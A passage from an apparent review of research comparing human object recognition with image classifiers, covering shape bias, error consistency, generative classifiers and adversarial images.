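| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's image network | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost only a fifth of its accuracy when surfaces in the pictures were smoothed, but almost three quarters when the pictures were broken up into small squares. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape rather than texture. Better training made the same design less vulnerable to the small squares, but EfficientNet, another convolutional network, remained vulnerable. CLIP's image network came closest to people.

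However, the two treatments were not equally strong. The researchers measured their effects at almost the same settings and found that smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference in strength may partly explain why accuracy fell more after shuffling. The comparison between observers is more reliable because they all saw the same pictures, and it shows that the older networks depended more than people did on both shape and texture.

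These results are compatible with Baker and colleagues', in which rearranging the parts confused people but left the networks' answers unchanged, because Baker and colleagues used black silhouettes rather than photographs. Once a silhouette's overall shape was gone, people had almost nothing else to go by, while the networks still had the stretches of outline they had been using. A shuffled photograph of a cat still contains fur, an eye and perhaps an ear, which are enough for people to recognise a cat, but cutting it into small squares breaks up the stretches of outline that the networks needed. So people don't depend on overall shape for every picture, even if they prefer it when it conflicts with texture.

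A network can prefer one cue without depending on it at all. If a network recognises cats equally well from their outline and from their fur, it will lose no accuracy when only one of these is missing, so a test like Burgert and colleagues' will show that it depends on neither. But if it classifies by fur whenever the two disagree, its shape bias will be 0. Similarly, ResNet-50 can classify by the elephant skin when the cues conflict and still do fairly well with smoother surfaces. Burgert and colleagues have shown that the cue-conflict images favour texture and that ResNet-50 needs texture less than many people had assumed. The title of their paper goes further than these findings, because the experiment didn't measure which cue the network follows when the two conflict.

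They also found that the features a classifier depends on vary with the task. The same design depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial photographs. Fields and housing estates have no characteristic outline, so it is sensible to classify them by texture.

Kim and colleagues tried to fix the score by showing networks pure shapes and pure textures separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as brain coral. A network gets 1 point if it ranks the right label first among all the labels, 1/2 if second, 1/100 if hundredth, and so on. Kim and colleagues average the points separately for shapes and textures, so a network that recognises neither can no longer get a humanlike score. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score,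 compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. More accurate networks of this design tended to be better with both shapes and textures. But the new test uses different categories for shape and texture, and never puts conflicting cues in one picture. The 0.49 therefore depends on how easy the chosen categories are, and is little help in predicting how the network would classify the elephant-skinned cat.

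### The arrangement of the parts

Neither shape bias nor these newer scores show whether a network uses the whole form of an object, since an hourglass could be recognisable from one curve. Psychologists call the arrangement of an object's parts its configural shape. In 2022, Baker and Elder tested whether networks use it by cutting silhouettes across the middle and flipping the lower half, but Doshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for symmetrical shapes.

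Doshi and colleagues instead used visual anagrams, each made of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both images contain the same pieces, so a model that only checks which pieces are present has to give the same answer for both. The researchers made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal, and a model scores only if it names both animals in a pair. Guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

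The 86 models' scores ranged from almost zero to nearly the human level. BagNet, which can't relate distant parts of a picture, got between 1% and 6% of the pairs right. This suggests that the edges where two pieces meet, which do change with the arrangement, weren't enough to find the answer. ResNet-50 got 17%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels got 24%, while SigLIP, a vision-language model like CLIP, got 78% with a transformer of the same size. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 76% and 75%, so comparing their accuracy there would not have shown this difference.

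A high shape bias didn't guarantee a high anagram score either. Training on restyled pictures greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all the models the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues found that the parts of a picture that most influenced a ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures were often small, richly textured fragments instead of the whole object. The rise from 22% to 81% in the original experiment therefore shows that training can turn a network away from misleading textures, but it isn't good evidence that the network learned to use the whole shape.

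To find out how the better models solved the anagrams, the researchers restricted which image patches could exchange information in DINOv2, a vision transformer to which they had added a classifier. When each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the model's final representation changed and its anagram score fell sharply, especially when the restriction applied to the middle layers. When each patch could exchange information only with more distant patches, almost nothing changed. This model's success therefore depended on relating distant parts of the picture, as one would expect if it used their arrangement.

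The comparison between models is less certain. The anagrams look like paintings on a grey background, and models trained on huge collections of web images have probably been trained on many more paintings than a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which may explain some of the gap between 24% and 78%. Requiring correct answers for both pictures in a pair also makes the gap look larger. If the two answers were independent, these scores would correspond to naming about 49% and 88% of single pictures correctly.

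*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the features of 25 vision transformers could be used to tell, patch by patch, the main object in a picture from its background. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to each model's features on ordinary photographs, then tested it on pictures in which random textures or colours filled both regions. For several models, the classifier was as accurate on these pictures as on the photographs. It also worked on abstract shapes, where it tended to pick out regions that were surrounded or that bulged outwards, as people do. People also favour symmetrical regions, but the models showed no clear sign of this. Models trained to label objects generally did worse on the random textures than the others.

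Many transformers therefore contain information about shape that doesn't depend on texture. This doesn't show that they use it to choose a label, because the added classifier was trained to find that information. The vision-language models whose answers didn't depend on the arrangement of figure and background in Rubin's vase may have had such information and not used it.

### Prediction or experiment?

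The disagreements about shape bias belong to a larger dispute about how to compare networks with people. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object to the common claim that networks are the best models of human object recognition. Supporters of that claim rely largely on benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict people's answers and the brain activity of monkeys. Bowers and colleagues reply that good predictions don't require similar mechanisms, since a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in an entirely different way.

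Photographs make this problem worse because their properties vary together. Faces resemble one another in shape, colour and texture, so a network that responds to the texture of skin could predict the activity of a brain that responds to the shape of faces. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one property at a time and see whether people and networks react alike. Some of Brain-Score's data come from such experiments, for example comparisons of photographs with line drawings, but the benchmark averages over the conditions and so loses the difference the experimenters were looking for. Bowers and colleagues say that, judged by controlled experiments, networks account for almost none of the findings of psychology.

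The history of shape bias mostly supports the use of controlled experiments. Researchers learned from a controlled experiment, not from ImageNet accuracy, that networks would call a cat with an elephant's skin texture an elephant. Shape bias became misleading as a measure when researchers reduced the experiment to one number and ranked models by it. But controlled experiments can mislead too. Geirhos and colleagues meant to change only the texture, but also changed the background and some of the contours. Researchers needed several manipulations, each with its own faults, to separate preference, dependence and the use of configural shape.

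The journal published the article with 29 commentaries. In one, Schrimpf, who helped create Brain-Score, and several co-authors defend public benchmarks and complain that Bowers and colleagues reject the leading models without offering alternatives. They have a point, since Bowers and colleagues admit that psychologists' own models typically can't identify objects in photographs. Models that can't do this can't be compared with people on the elephant-skinned cat.

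Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) agree that some claims about networks were exaggerated, but they reject pessimism. They argue that a good model should both predict and explain, and that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". The anagram scores support the second claim for one limitation. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, are less hopeful about the usual kind of progress. They report that networks' strategies have become less like people's as networks have become larger and more accurate, and they propose changing how networks learn.

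Other commentators would change the task. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, recommend keeping deep learning but giving networks problems that vision evolved to solve, such as understanding a scene or preparing a skilled action. Slagter (2023) adds that people perceive actively, guided by what they already know, while networks usually just receive pictures. The BagNet results make the proposal about tasks plausible, because they show that patches of 9 by 9 pixels are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs correctly within five guesses. Picking up a teapot, by contrast, requires knowing where the handle is relative to the spout.

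## Do people and classifiers fail on the same unfamiliar images?

A cat with an elephant's skin is an out-of-distribution image, meaning that it differs systematically from the pictures a model learned from. Researchers also make such images in simpler ways, by adding noise to a photograph, blurring it, reducing the object to a black silhouette or turning the picture upside down. People and good networks both label nearly every clear photograph correctly, so they make too few mistakes to compare. They make more mistakes on unfamiliar images, so researchers can test whether people and networks make the same ones.

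The term suits networks better than people, because a classifier trained on ImageNet has a known set of training pictures, while people learn from a lifetime of looking, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* Even for networks, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is no longer sharp, because the hundreds of millions of web images used to train some models probably include many sketches and greyscale photographs.

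In 2018 networks did badly on tests with unfamiliar images. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues trained networks on distorted photographs. The networks became better than people at recognising pictures with the distortion they had trained on, but the training helped little with other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel a little lighter or darker. The two look much alike to people, but training on salt-and-pepper noise did not prepare a network for uniform noise.

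### Seventeen sets of altered pictures

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, using 17 sets of pictures and 85,120 answers from 90 people. Five of the sets consist of sketches, silhouettes, line drawings of edges, photographs repainted in the style of paintings, and cue-conflict images. The other twelve contain photographs altered by, for example, noise, blur, false colours, lower contrast or rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Unlike in 2018, several people saw the same pictures, so the researchers could compare mistakes picture by picture.

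Rotation is the only odd viewpoint among the 17 sets, and it is mild because an upside-down photograph of a chair still shows the chair's usual side. A photograph taken from underneath would show a side that people rarely see. Other researchers have collected pictures of familiar objects in strange poses, but most collections of unfamiliar images don't include people's answers to compare with the classifiers'.

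The best of the 52 models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. The largest gains came from training on more pictures, between 14 million and 940 million instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million. Training without labels made little difference. Three networks trained this way did unusually well with noise and low contrast, but ordinary networks did equally well when the researchers altered their training pictures in the same way. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to mislead a model, did worse than others with random distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees halved these networks' accuracy.

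Some classifiers now categorise these pictures more accurately than people do. According to Wolff and colleagues, people average 72% over the 17 sets, compared with 78% for a large, openly available version of CLIP and 80% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable weights. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and would do better with more time, so the comparison covers only their quickest judgements.

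### Counting shared mistakes

These percentages don't show whether people and models fail on the same pictures, which is what error consistency measures. Suppose two observers each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both should be right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. They should therefore agree on 68%, where "agree" means that both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a share of the most there could be:

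$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}, \qquad p_{exp} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two observers' accuracies, and the other symbols stand for the observed and expected agreement. If the observers agree on 76% of the pictures, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25.

| Of 100 pictures | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| both right | 64 | 68 |
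| both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| only the first right | 16 | 12 |
| only the second right | 16 | 12 |

A score of 0 means that the mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts, and a negative score means that the observers tend to fail on different pictures. Wolff and colleagues report that pairs of people average 0.43 over the 17 sets, although Chang Ortega and colleagues put the figure at about 0.39. The large version of CLIP scores 0.28 with people. If two observers each got 80 of 100 pictures right, they would share about 11 of their 20 mistakes at a score of 0.43, and between 8 and 9 at 0.28. So people also differ quite a lot from one another in which pictures they get wrong.

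Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that most networks made much the same mistakes as one another, whatever their design and whether or not they had learned from labels. They think the networks had learned the same shortcuts, meaning features that happen to predict the labels in a particular collection of photographs. As evidence, they compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the other on repainted ones. These two networks' mistakes were much less alike than those of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were trained on the same pictures.

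For sketches, though, the researchers found the first models whose mistakes overlapped more with people's than with those of standard networks. CLIP was one of the most human-like, and they tried to find out why. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet with labels from CLIP, but this did not make the network more robust, so better labels are an unlikely explanation. A ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method did very poorly on unfamiliar images, so the method isn't enough by itself.

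### Turning an image generator into a classifier

In 1867 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain may have to infer what caused the signals it gets from the eyes. To do that, it would need a model of how things produce images. An ordinary classifier has no such model, because it only learns to tell labels apart. An image generator has to learn much more about what things look like, so if Helmholtz was right, it might categorise images more like people do.

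Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested this by making three image generators classify pictures. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models like the one that produced the visual anagrams, so they can remove noise from a picture under the guidance of a text prompt. Suppose the test picture is a dog with a texture made of clocks. The program adds random noise to it. The generator then restores it 16 times, once with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog.", once with "A bad photo of a clock." and so on through the categories. The program compares each restored picture with the original and repeats this with different amounts of noise. The label with the smallest average difference is the answer:

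$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\left[ w_t \, \lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, k, t) \rVert^2 \right]$$

In this formula, x is the original picture, x_t is the same picture with an amount of noise t between 0 and 1, and x̃ is the version restored with the prompt for label k. The squared double bars mean that the program squares the difference at every pixel and adds the results. For Stable Diffusion, it does this on a compressed version of the picture. 𝔼 is an average over many random draws of noise. The weight w_t is e to the power of −7t, about 0.5 when t is 0.1 and 0.002 when t is 0.9, so the answer depends mostly on restorations from light noise.

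The method works because the average difference approximately measures how improbable the picture is under each label. If all 16 labels are equally likely beforehand, the label that makes the picture most probable is also the one most likely to be correct. The third generator, Parti, produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence, and can directly calculate the picture's probability under each label. None of the three generators had been trained to classify images.

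The method is far too slow for practical use because the program needs at least one restoration per label. With a fourth generator, Muse, it did no better than guessing, even on clear photographs. When Muse couldn't produce a plausible version of the picture for a label, it left the picture almost unchanged. That label then had the smallest difference, so the program chose it.

The table gives the results for the other three, with some ordinary models for comparison. The figures for people come from Wolff and colleagues. Shape bias is the share of decisions made by shape on cue-conflict images.

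| | Shape bias | Accuracy, 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

All three generators have a shape bias within the 92% to 99% range of individual people. Imagen also had higher error consistency with people than any earlier model. The other two generators did no better than CLIP on that measure over all 17 sets. On the cue-conflict images alone, however, the generators' mistakes were more like people's than like those of ordinary classifiers. All three were much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures. They also had trouble producing a rotated or upside-down dog on request, so the weakness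 seems to lie in what they had learned about images.

Jaini and colleagues also gave the duck-rabbit to Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Muse. When prompted for a duck, the generators turned the drawing into a duck facing left, and when prompted for a rabbit, they turned it into a rabbit facing right, as people see the two animals. They also put a face in the right place on a rock that people see as a face. Jaini and colleagues take this as evidence that the generators "understand" the illusions. The correct positions of the parts suggest that the generators have access to both readings of the duck-rabbit. But each prompt named what to draw, so a useful control would be to ask for an animal people don't see in the drawing, such as a turtle.

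Jaini and colleagues suspected that the generators' shape bias came from the noise used to train them, which hides fine texture more than overall shape. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and its error consistency with people rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24. When they added noise to the test pictures as well, its shape bias reached 78%, but its error consistency fell to 0.18 and its accuracy on the 17 sets fell to 43%, compared with 56% for the ordinary network. So a stronger shape bias didn't always come with more human-like mistakes.

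### The effect of blurring

Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation for Imagen's results, which is that the test pictures had been shrunk. Jaini and colleagues had reduced them from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64, the size Imagen works on. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. Both are forms of low-pass filtering, which keeps gradual changes in brightness across a picture and removes rapid ones.

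To test this explanation, Wolff and colleagues changed only the pictures they gave to the large version of CLIP, which is not a generative model. In one test they shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again, and in another they blurred it slightly.

| | Shape bias | Accuracy, 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large CLIP, original pictures | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
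| Large CLIP, shrunk pictures | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| Large CLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

Shrinking the pictures gave CLIP a higher error consistency than Imagen's. Blurring them raised it further and also brought CLIP's shape bias and accuracy to the human averages. Most of the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested also became more consistent with people as blurring increased, up to a point, and then became less so. The researchers also had a program search for the best filter. The filter it found kept mainly the coarse information, and error consistency reached 0.38, which is probably a slight overestimate because the program fitted the filter to the same pictures used to test it. Filters that kept only fine detail led to much lower accuracy and error consistency.

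Blur may help because it removes fine detail that people can't see. The optics of the eye already blur what reaches the retina, and people are less sensitive to very fine patterns than to coarser ones. They take in even less fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues found that their best blur was similar to measurements of how much contrast people need to see stripes of different widths, adjusted for this short viewing time. Filtering the pictures according to these measurements gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as the best blur. Earlier comparisons were therefore partly unfair, since the networks received detail that the people in the experiment couldn't make out. If this explanation is correct, the same blur may not help with pictures that people can study for longer. That would be difficult to test, because people then make few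 mistakes and move their eyes around the picture.

These results remove the main reason for thinking that Imagen made human-like mistakes because it was a generator. They show that shrinking the pictures is enough to produce the effect in another model, though not that it produced the effect in Imagen. Shrinking can't explain the shape bias of the other generators, 92% for Parti and 93% for Stable Diffusion, because they received pictures larger than the originals (256 by 256 and 512 by 512 pixels). Their error consistency was no higher than CLIP's, so it hardly needs a special explanation.

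### Easier and harder distortions

Averages over 17 sets combine pictures that nearly everyone recognises with pictures that nobody does. Reducing contrast to 50% barely affects people, but at 1% they can only guess. Xu and colleagues therefore used the answers collected for the 2021 study to rank conditions, such as a particular strength of blur, by how difficult people found them. They did not rank single pictures.

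Their score for a condition depends on people's accuracy a, which they converted to a logit, the natural logarithm of a / (1 − a). This spreads out accuracies close to 100%. They then measured how far the average logit for the distorted pictures lay from the average for undistorted ones, in units of the standard deviation for undistorted pictures:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{distorted} - \bar{l}_{undistorted}}{s_{undistorted}}$$

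The average logit for undistorted pictures was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of just under 90%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A condition in which people get half the pictures right has a logit of 0, so its score is (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6.

A statistical procedure divided the scores into four groups. In the easiest group, people did about as well as with ordinary photographs. In the hardest, they were guessing, so Xu and colleagues left that group out when comparing people with models. The two groups in between can be called moderately hard and very hard. In the moderately hard conditions, people tended to fail on the same pictures, probably those that were already a little unclear. In the very hard conditions, they differed more in which pictures they got wrong.

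The difficulty also affected which of the 31 models were most like people. In the moderately hard conditions, vision-language models and convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers, although the transformers were often at least as accurate. In the very hard conditions, vision-language models and vision transformers were closer than convolutional networks, whose error consistency fell almost to zero with strong blur or noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely on texture, which survives mild distortion but not severe distortion. This explanation fits the evidence on cue-conflict images, but they didn't test it directly.

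Xu and colleagues also measured how often people and models chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. In the moderately hard conditions, several models agreed with people almost as often as two people agreed with each other. So although models often fail on different pictures from people, when both get the same picture wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong category.

The differences between the three families may not come from their designs. The vision-language models had trained on far more pictures than most of the others, and the transformer group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Only four people took part in each condition, so the human baseline is fairly rough. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model approaches the agreement between people, but they gave the models unblurred pictures. Blurring brought Wolff and colleagues' version of CLIP to 0.37, much closer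 to the human 0.43.

### Between labelling and generating

Imagen, CLIP and ResNet-50 differ in design, size, training data and what they learned to do, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Chang Ortega and colleagues instead trained 11 networks with the same design and data, varying the weight on modelling pictures, as opposed to labelling them, from 0 to 1 across the networks in steps of 0.1. The network with a weight of 0.8 most closely matched people's uncertainty about CIFAR-10 photographs.

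That was one of six comparisons with people, and a mixture did best in all six. The best weight was between 0.5 and 0.6 for error consistency on the 17 sets, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.3 for relying on the parts of a picture that people had marked as informative. The shape bias of the best mixtures was close to 70%, well above ResNet-50's. Chang Ortega and colleagues explain this by saying that a network can often predict the label from a patch of texture, but has to learn how the parts of a picture fit together to model the whole picture.

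Comparing networks with different designs can be misleading. An earlier study found that a generative network predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a classifier with a different design did. When the designs were the same, a network trained only on labels predicted these judgements better than one trained only to model pictures, and a network trained on an even mixture of the two tasks did better than both.

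The fact that a mixture came first in all six comparisons is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine of the 11 networks were mixtures. If the weight made no difference, a mixture would still come first in 9 out of 11 comparisons on average, and in all six about 30% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The network with a weight of 1 had also never learned to use its label outputs, so it was bound to do badly wherever the test required labels. Better evidence is that error consistency rose and fell fairly steadily around the middle weights, instead of varying erratically between networks. Even the best mixtures had lower error consistency than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, though those had trained on far more varied pictures, with text. Some training in modelling images may well help a network make more human-like mistakes, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer a pure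 generator.

### Do more accurate models fail more like people?

In the 2021 comparison, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly on sketches, silhouettes, line drawings of edges, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, so networks that made fewer mistakes also made more human-like ones. On the other 12 sets, more accurate networks were no more consistent with people. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall but still had poor error consistency.

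People were also more accurate than the networks on the five sets and less accurate on the twelve. This matters because a difference in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be. If a person is right on 80% of the pictures, a model that is also right on 80% could have an error consistency of 1 with that person, if it failed on exactly the same pictures. A model that is right on 95% can reach at most 0.35, even if the person failed on every picture the model got wrong, because the person also failed on many that the model got right. A perfect model always scores 0, because its observed agreement with the person, 80%, is the same as the agreement expected by chance.

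As a model's accuracy rises, the highest score it can get therefore rises until it reaches the human level, then falls, so its actual score must eventually fall too. Wolff and colleagues calculated the limits for the 17 sets together. The highest possible error consistency with people is 0.674, at 67% accuracy, and the limit falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. These limits may explain part of the contrast between the five sets and the twelve.

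To see what else matters, one can compare models that are about as accurate as people. All of these have an overall accuracy between 71% and 73%:

| | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on 14 million labelled images | 0.21 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 0.31 |
| Large CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 |
| Another person | 0.43 |

The comparison isn't exact, because models with the same overall accuracy can still be more or less accurate than people on particular image sets. But the differences are large, and they suggest that the training data and the detail available in the picture strongly influence which mistakes a model makes. This fits with Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that training data and objective mattered more than model design for matching people's judgements of similarity.

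Linsley and Serre observed that as networks have become more accurate, what they rely on in an image has become less like what people rely on. This is harder to explain by arithmetic, because a highly accurate network could still rely on the same things as people. Any feature that predicts the label can raise accuracy on ImageNet, so a network can keep improving there by using features that people ignore.

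A machine could exceed human accuracy by using the same features as people more reliably, so Wolff and colleagues' further claim that such a machine must use features that people don't use doesn't follow. The people in these experiments had a fifth of a second for each picture and must sometimes have missed things through inattention. A more reliable machine would be right about pictures that people got wrong, which would lower its error consistency even though it recognised objects in the same way.

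## What do adversarial images show about the categories?

Adversarial images give more direct evidence than accuracy that classifiers use features people ignore. These are images built or altered so that a model misclassifies them, and the best-known kind looks exactly like the original photograph to people. Szegedy and colleagues described such images in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The most famous example is from *Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Their network labelled a photograph "panda", but after a change that nobody can see, it labelled it "gibbon", with an output of 99.3%. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the change was smaller than one step between the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file,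 so such a file can't store it.

As Elsayed and colleagues stress, an image is adversarial if someone designed it to cause a mistake, even if people can see that it has been changed. If the definition also required that people notice nothing, nobody could make an adversarial image for people.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear score. Suppose a classifier computed its score for "dog" by multiplying each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by a weight and adding up the results. The numbers run from 0 to 1, so one brightness step is 1/255. Someone who knows the weights can raise every number that has a positive weight by one step and lower every number that has a negative weight by one step. Each change then pushes the score up. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the total is

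$$\Delta s = \sum_i |w_i| \times \frac{1}{255} = \frac{150{,}528 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 5.9$$

The cat photograph in the earlier example scored 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for lorry. Adding 5.9 to the dog score alone would raise the output for "dog" from 0.27 to 0.99, although no single pixel value would have changed visibly.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because about half of the changes raise the score and the other half lower it. If all the weights were the same size, random one-step changes would typically shift the score by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. The number of inputs also matters. In a picture made of 100 numbers, one-step changes could add at most 0.004.

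Real networks are non-linear, but they behave roughly linearly close to any given picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that researchers first blamed adversarial images on the networks' non-linear parts. They later decided that the networks treated pictures far from their training examples too linearly, so that small differences could build up from layer to layer.

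### Nonsense images

*Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2015), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, describes some adversarial images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". The researchers produced their images with a program that imitates evolution. A network labelled them with great confidence, identifying one set of slanting lines as "baseball" and patches of coloured static as "robin" or "armadillo". Other researchers have made adversarial objects. Buckner describes patterned glasses that led a face-recognition network to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

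Many people concluded that classifiers categorise in a fundamentally different way from humans. They reasoned that a network that sorted pictures by how animals look would label a picture "panda" as long as it looked like a panda, and would never label static "robin". On this view, networks agree with people about ordinary photographs for some other reason, and stop agreeing as soon as the pictures become unusual. Goodfellow and colleagues compared what networks have learned to a Potemkin village, impressive fronts with nothing behind them.

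The argument assumes that the added patterns are meaningless and that people don't respond to them. It also assumes that two systems that give different answers must have different underlying abilities. Researchers have challenged all three assumptions, with mixed success.

### Patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns are meaningless. They trained a network on ordinary photographs, then altered photographs until it mislabelled them, for example labelling a cat as "dog". They then trained a second network only on the altered photographs, each paired with the first network's wrong label. To a person, these labels would look like mistakes, yet the second network labelled new, unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. It must have learned about dogs from the faint patterns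 added to pictures of other things, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs.

Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so knowledge could have passed from the first network to the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that the knowledge could only have passed through the patterns. They also tried removing such patterns from the training pictures. Networks trained on the cleaned pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, as expected if the patterns had been useful.

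Researchers call these patterns non-robust features because they predict the label but a slight change to the picture can reverse them. Networks that train on similar photographs learn many of the same features, which helps explain why an image made to fool one network often fools others, frequently into giving the same wrong label.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. The puzzle is why we should expect emeralds to stay green. W. V. Quine answered that people evolved to notice some similarities and not others because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. A classifier has no such history, so its category "dog" could match ours on every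 ordinary photograph and differ on an altered one, as "grue" differs from "green" after the specified time.

Buckner doesn't assume that this makes the classifier's category worse. The features might be real properties of dogs that people can't see. Many birds, for example, have four kinds of colour-detecting cell and can see real differences in plumage that are invisible to most people. The features might also be artefacts, which arise from the way an instrument processes what it receives. A lens flare is a reliable sign of a bright light near the camera's field of view, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape.

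If networks with different designs and training pictures all respond to a feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of one network. The transfer of adversarial images between networks is therefore some evidence that the networks are responding to real properties. But many networks learn from the same photographs, so a quirk in how people took or stored those photographs could also make adversarial images transfer.

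The first assumption was therefore wrong, at least for some adversarial images, but this doesn't show that classifiers are more human-like. A network that has learned real signs of dogs that people can't see is a better classifier than its critics thought, but it still uses features that people don't use to recognise dogs.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned the second assumption, that these images mean nothing to people. They showed participants adversarial images, told them that a machine had given the images surprising labels, and asked them to guess the labels. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 of the nonsense images, each with the network's label and another label picked at random. Participants chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants chose it more often than chance.

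Later experiments made the task harder. People had to choose between the network's top two labels, for example "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob, or from all 48 labels. In one version the researchers didn't mention a machine and just asked "What is this?", and the results were almost the same. The experiments also used images that look like static, handwritten digits that had been altered, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading surfaces, such as an orange that a network labels "power drill". In every experiment, at least 81% of people agreed with the network more often than chance.

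Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that these percentages gave a misleading impression. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded people would agree with it. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images. The table shows how often people chose the network's label on average:

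| Images and task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonsense, two labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| nonsense, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| nonsense, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| static, eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| altered digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| altered patch in a photograph | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| objects with misleading surfaces | 83% | 60% | 50% |

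Agreement also varied greatly between images. With 48 labels to choose from, it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, while a few images, such as the one labelled "chainlink fence", looked like what their labels named. On average, the network's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular answer.

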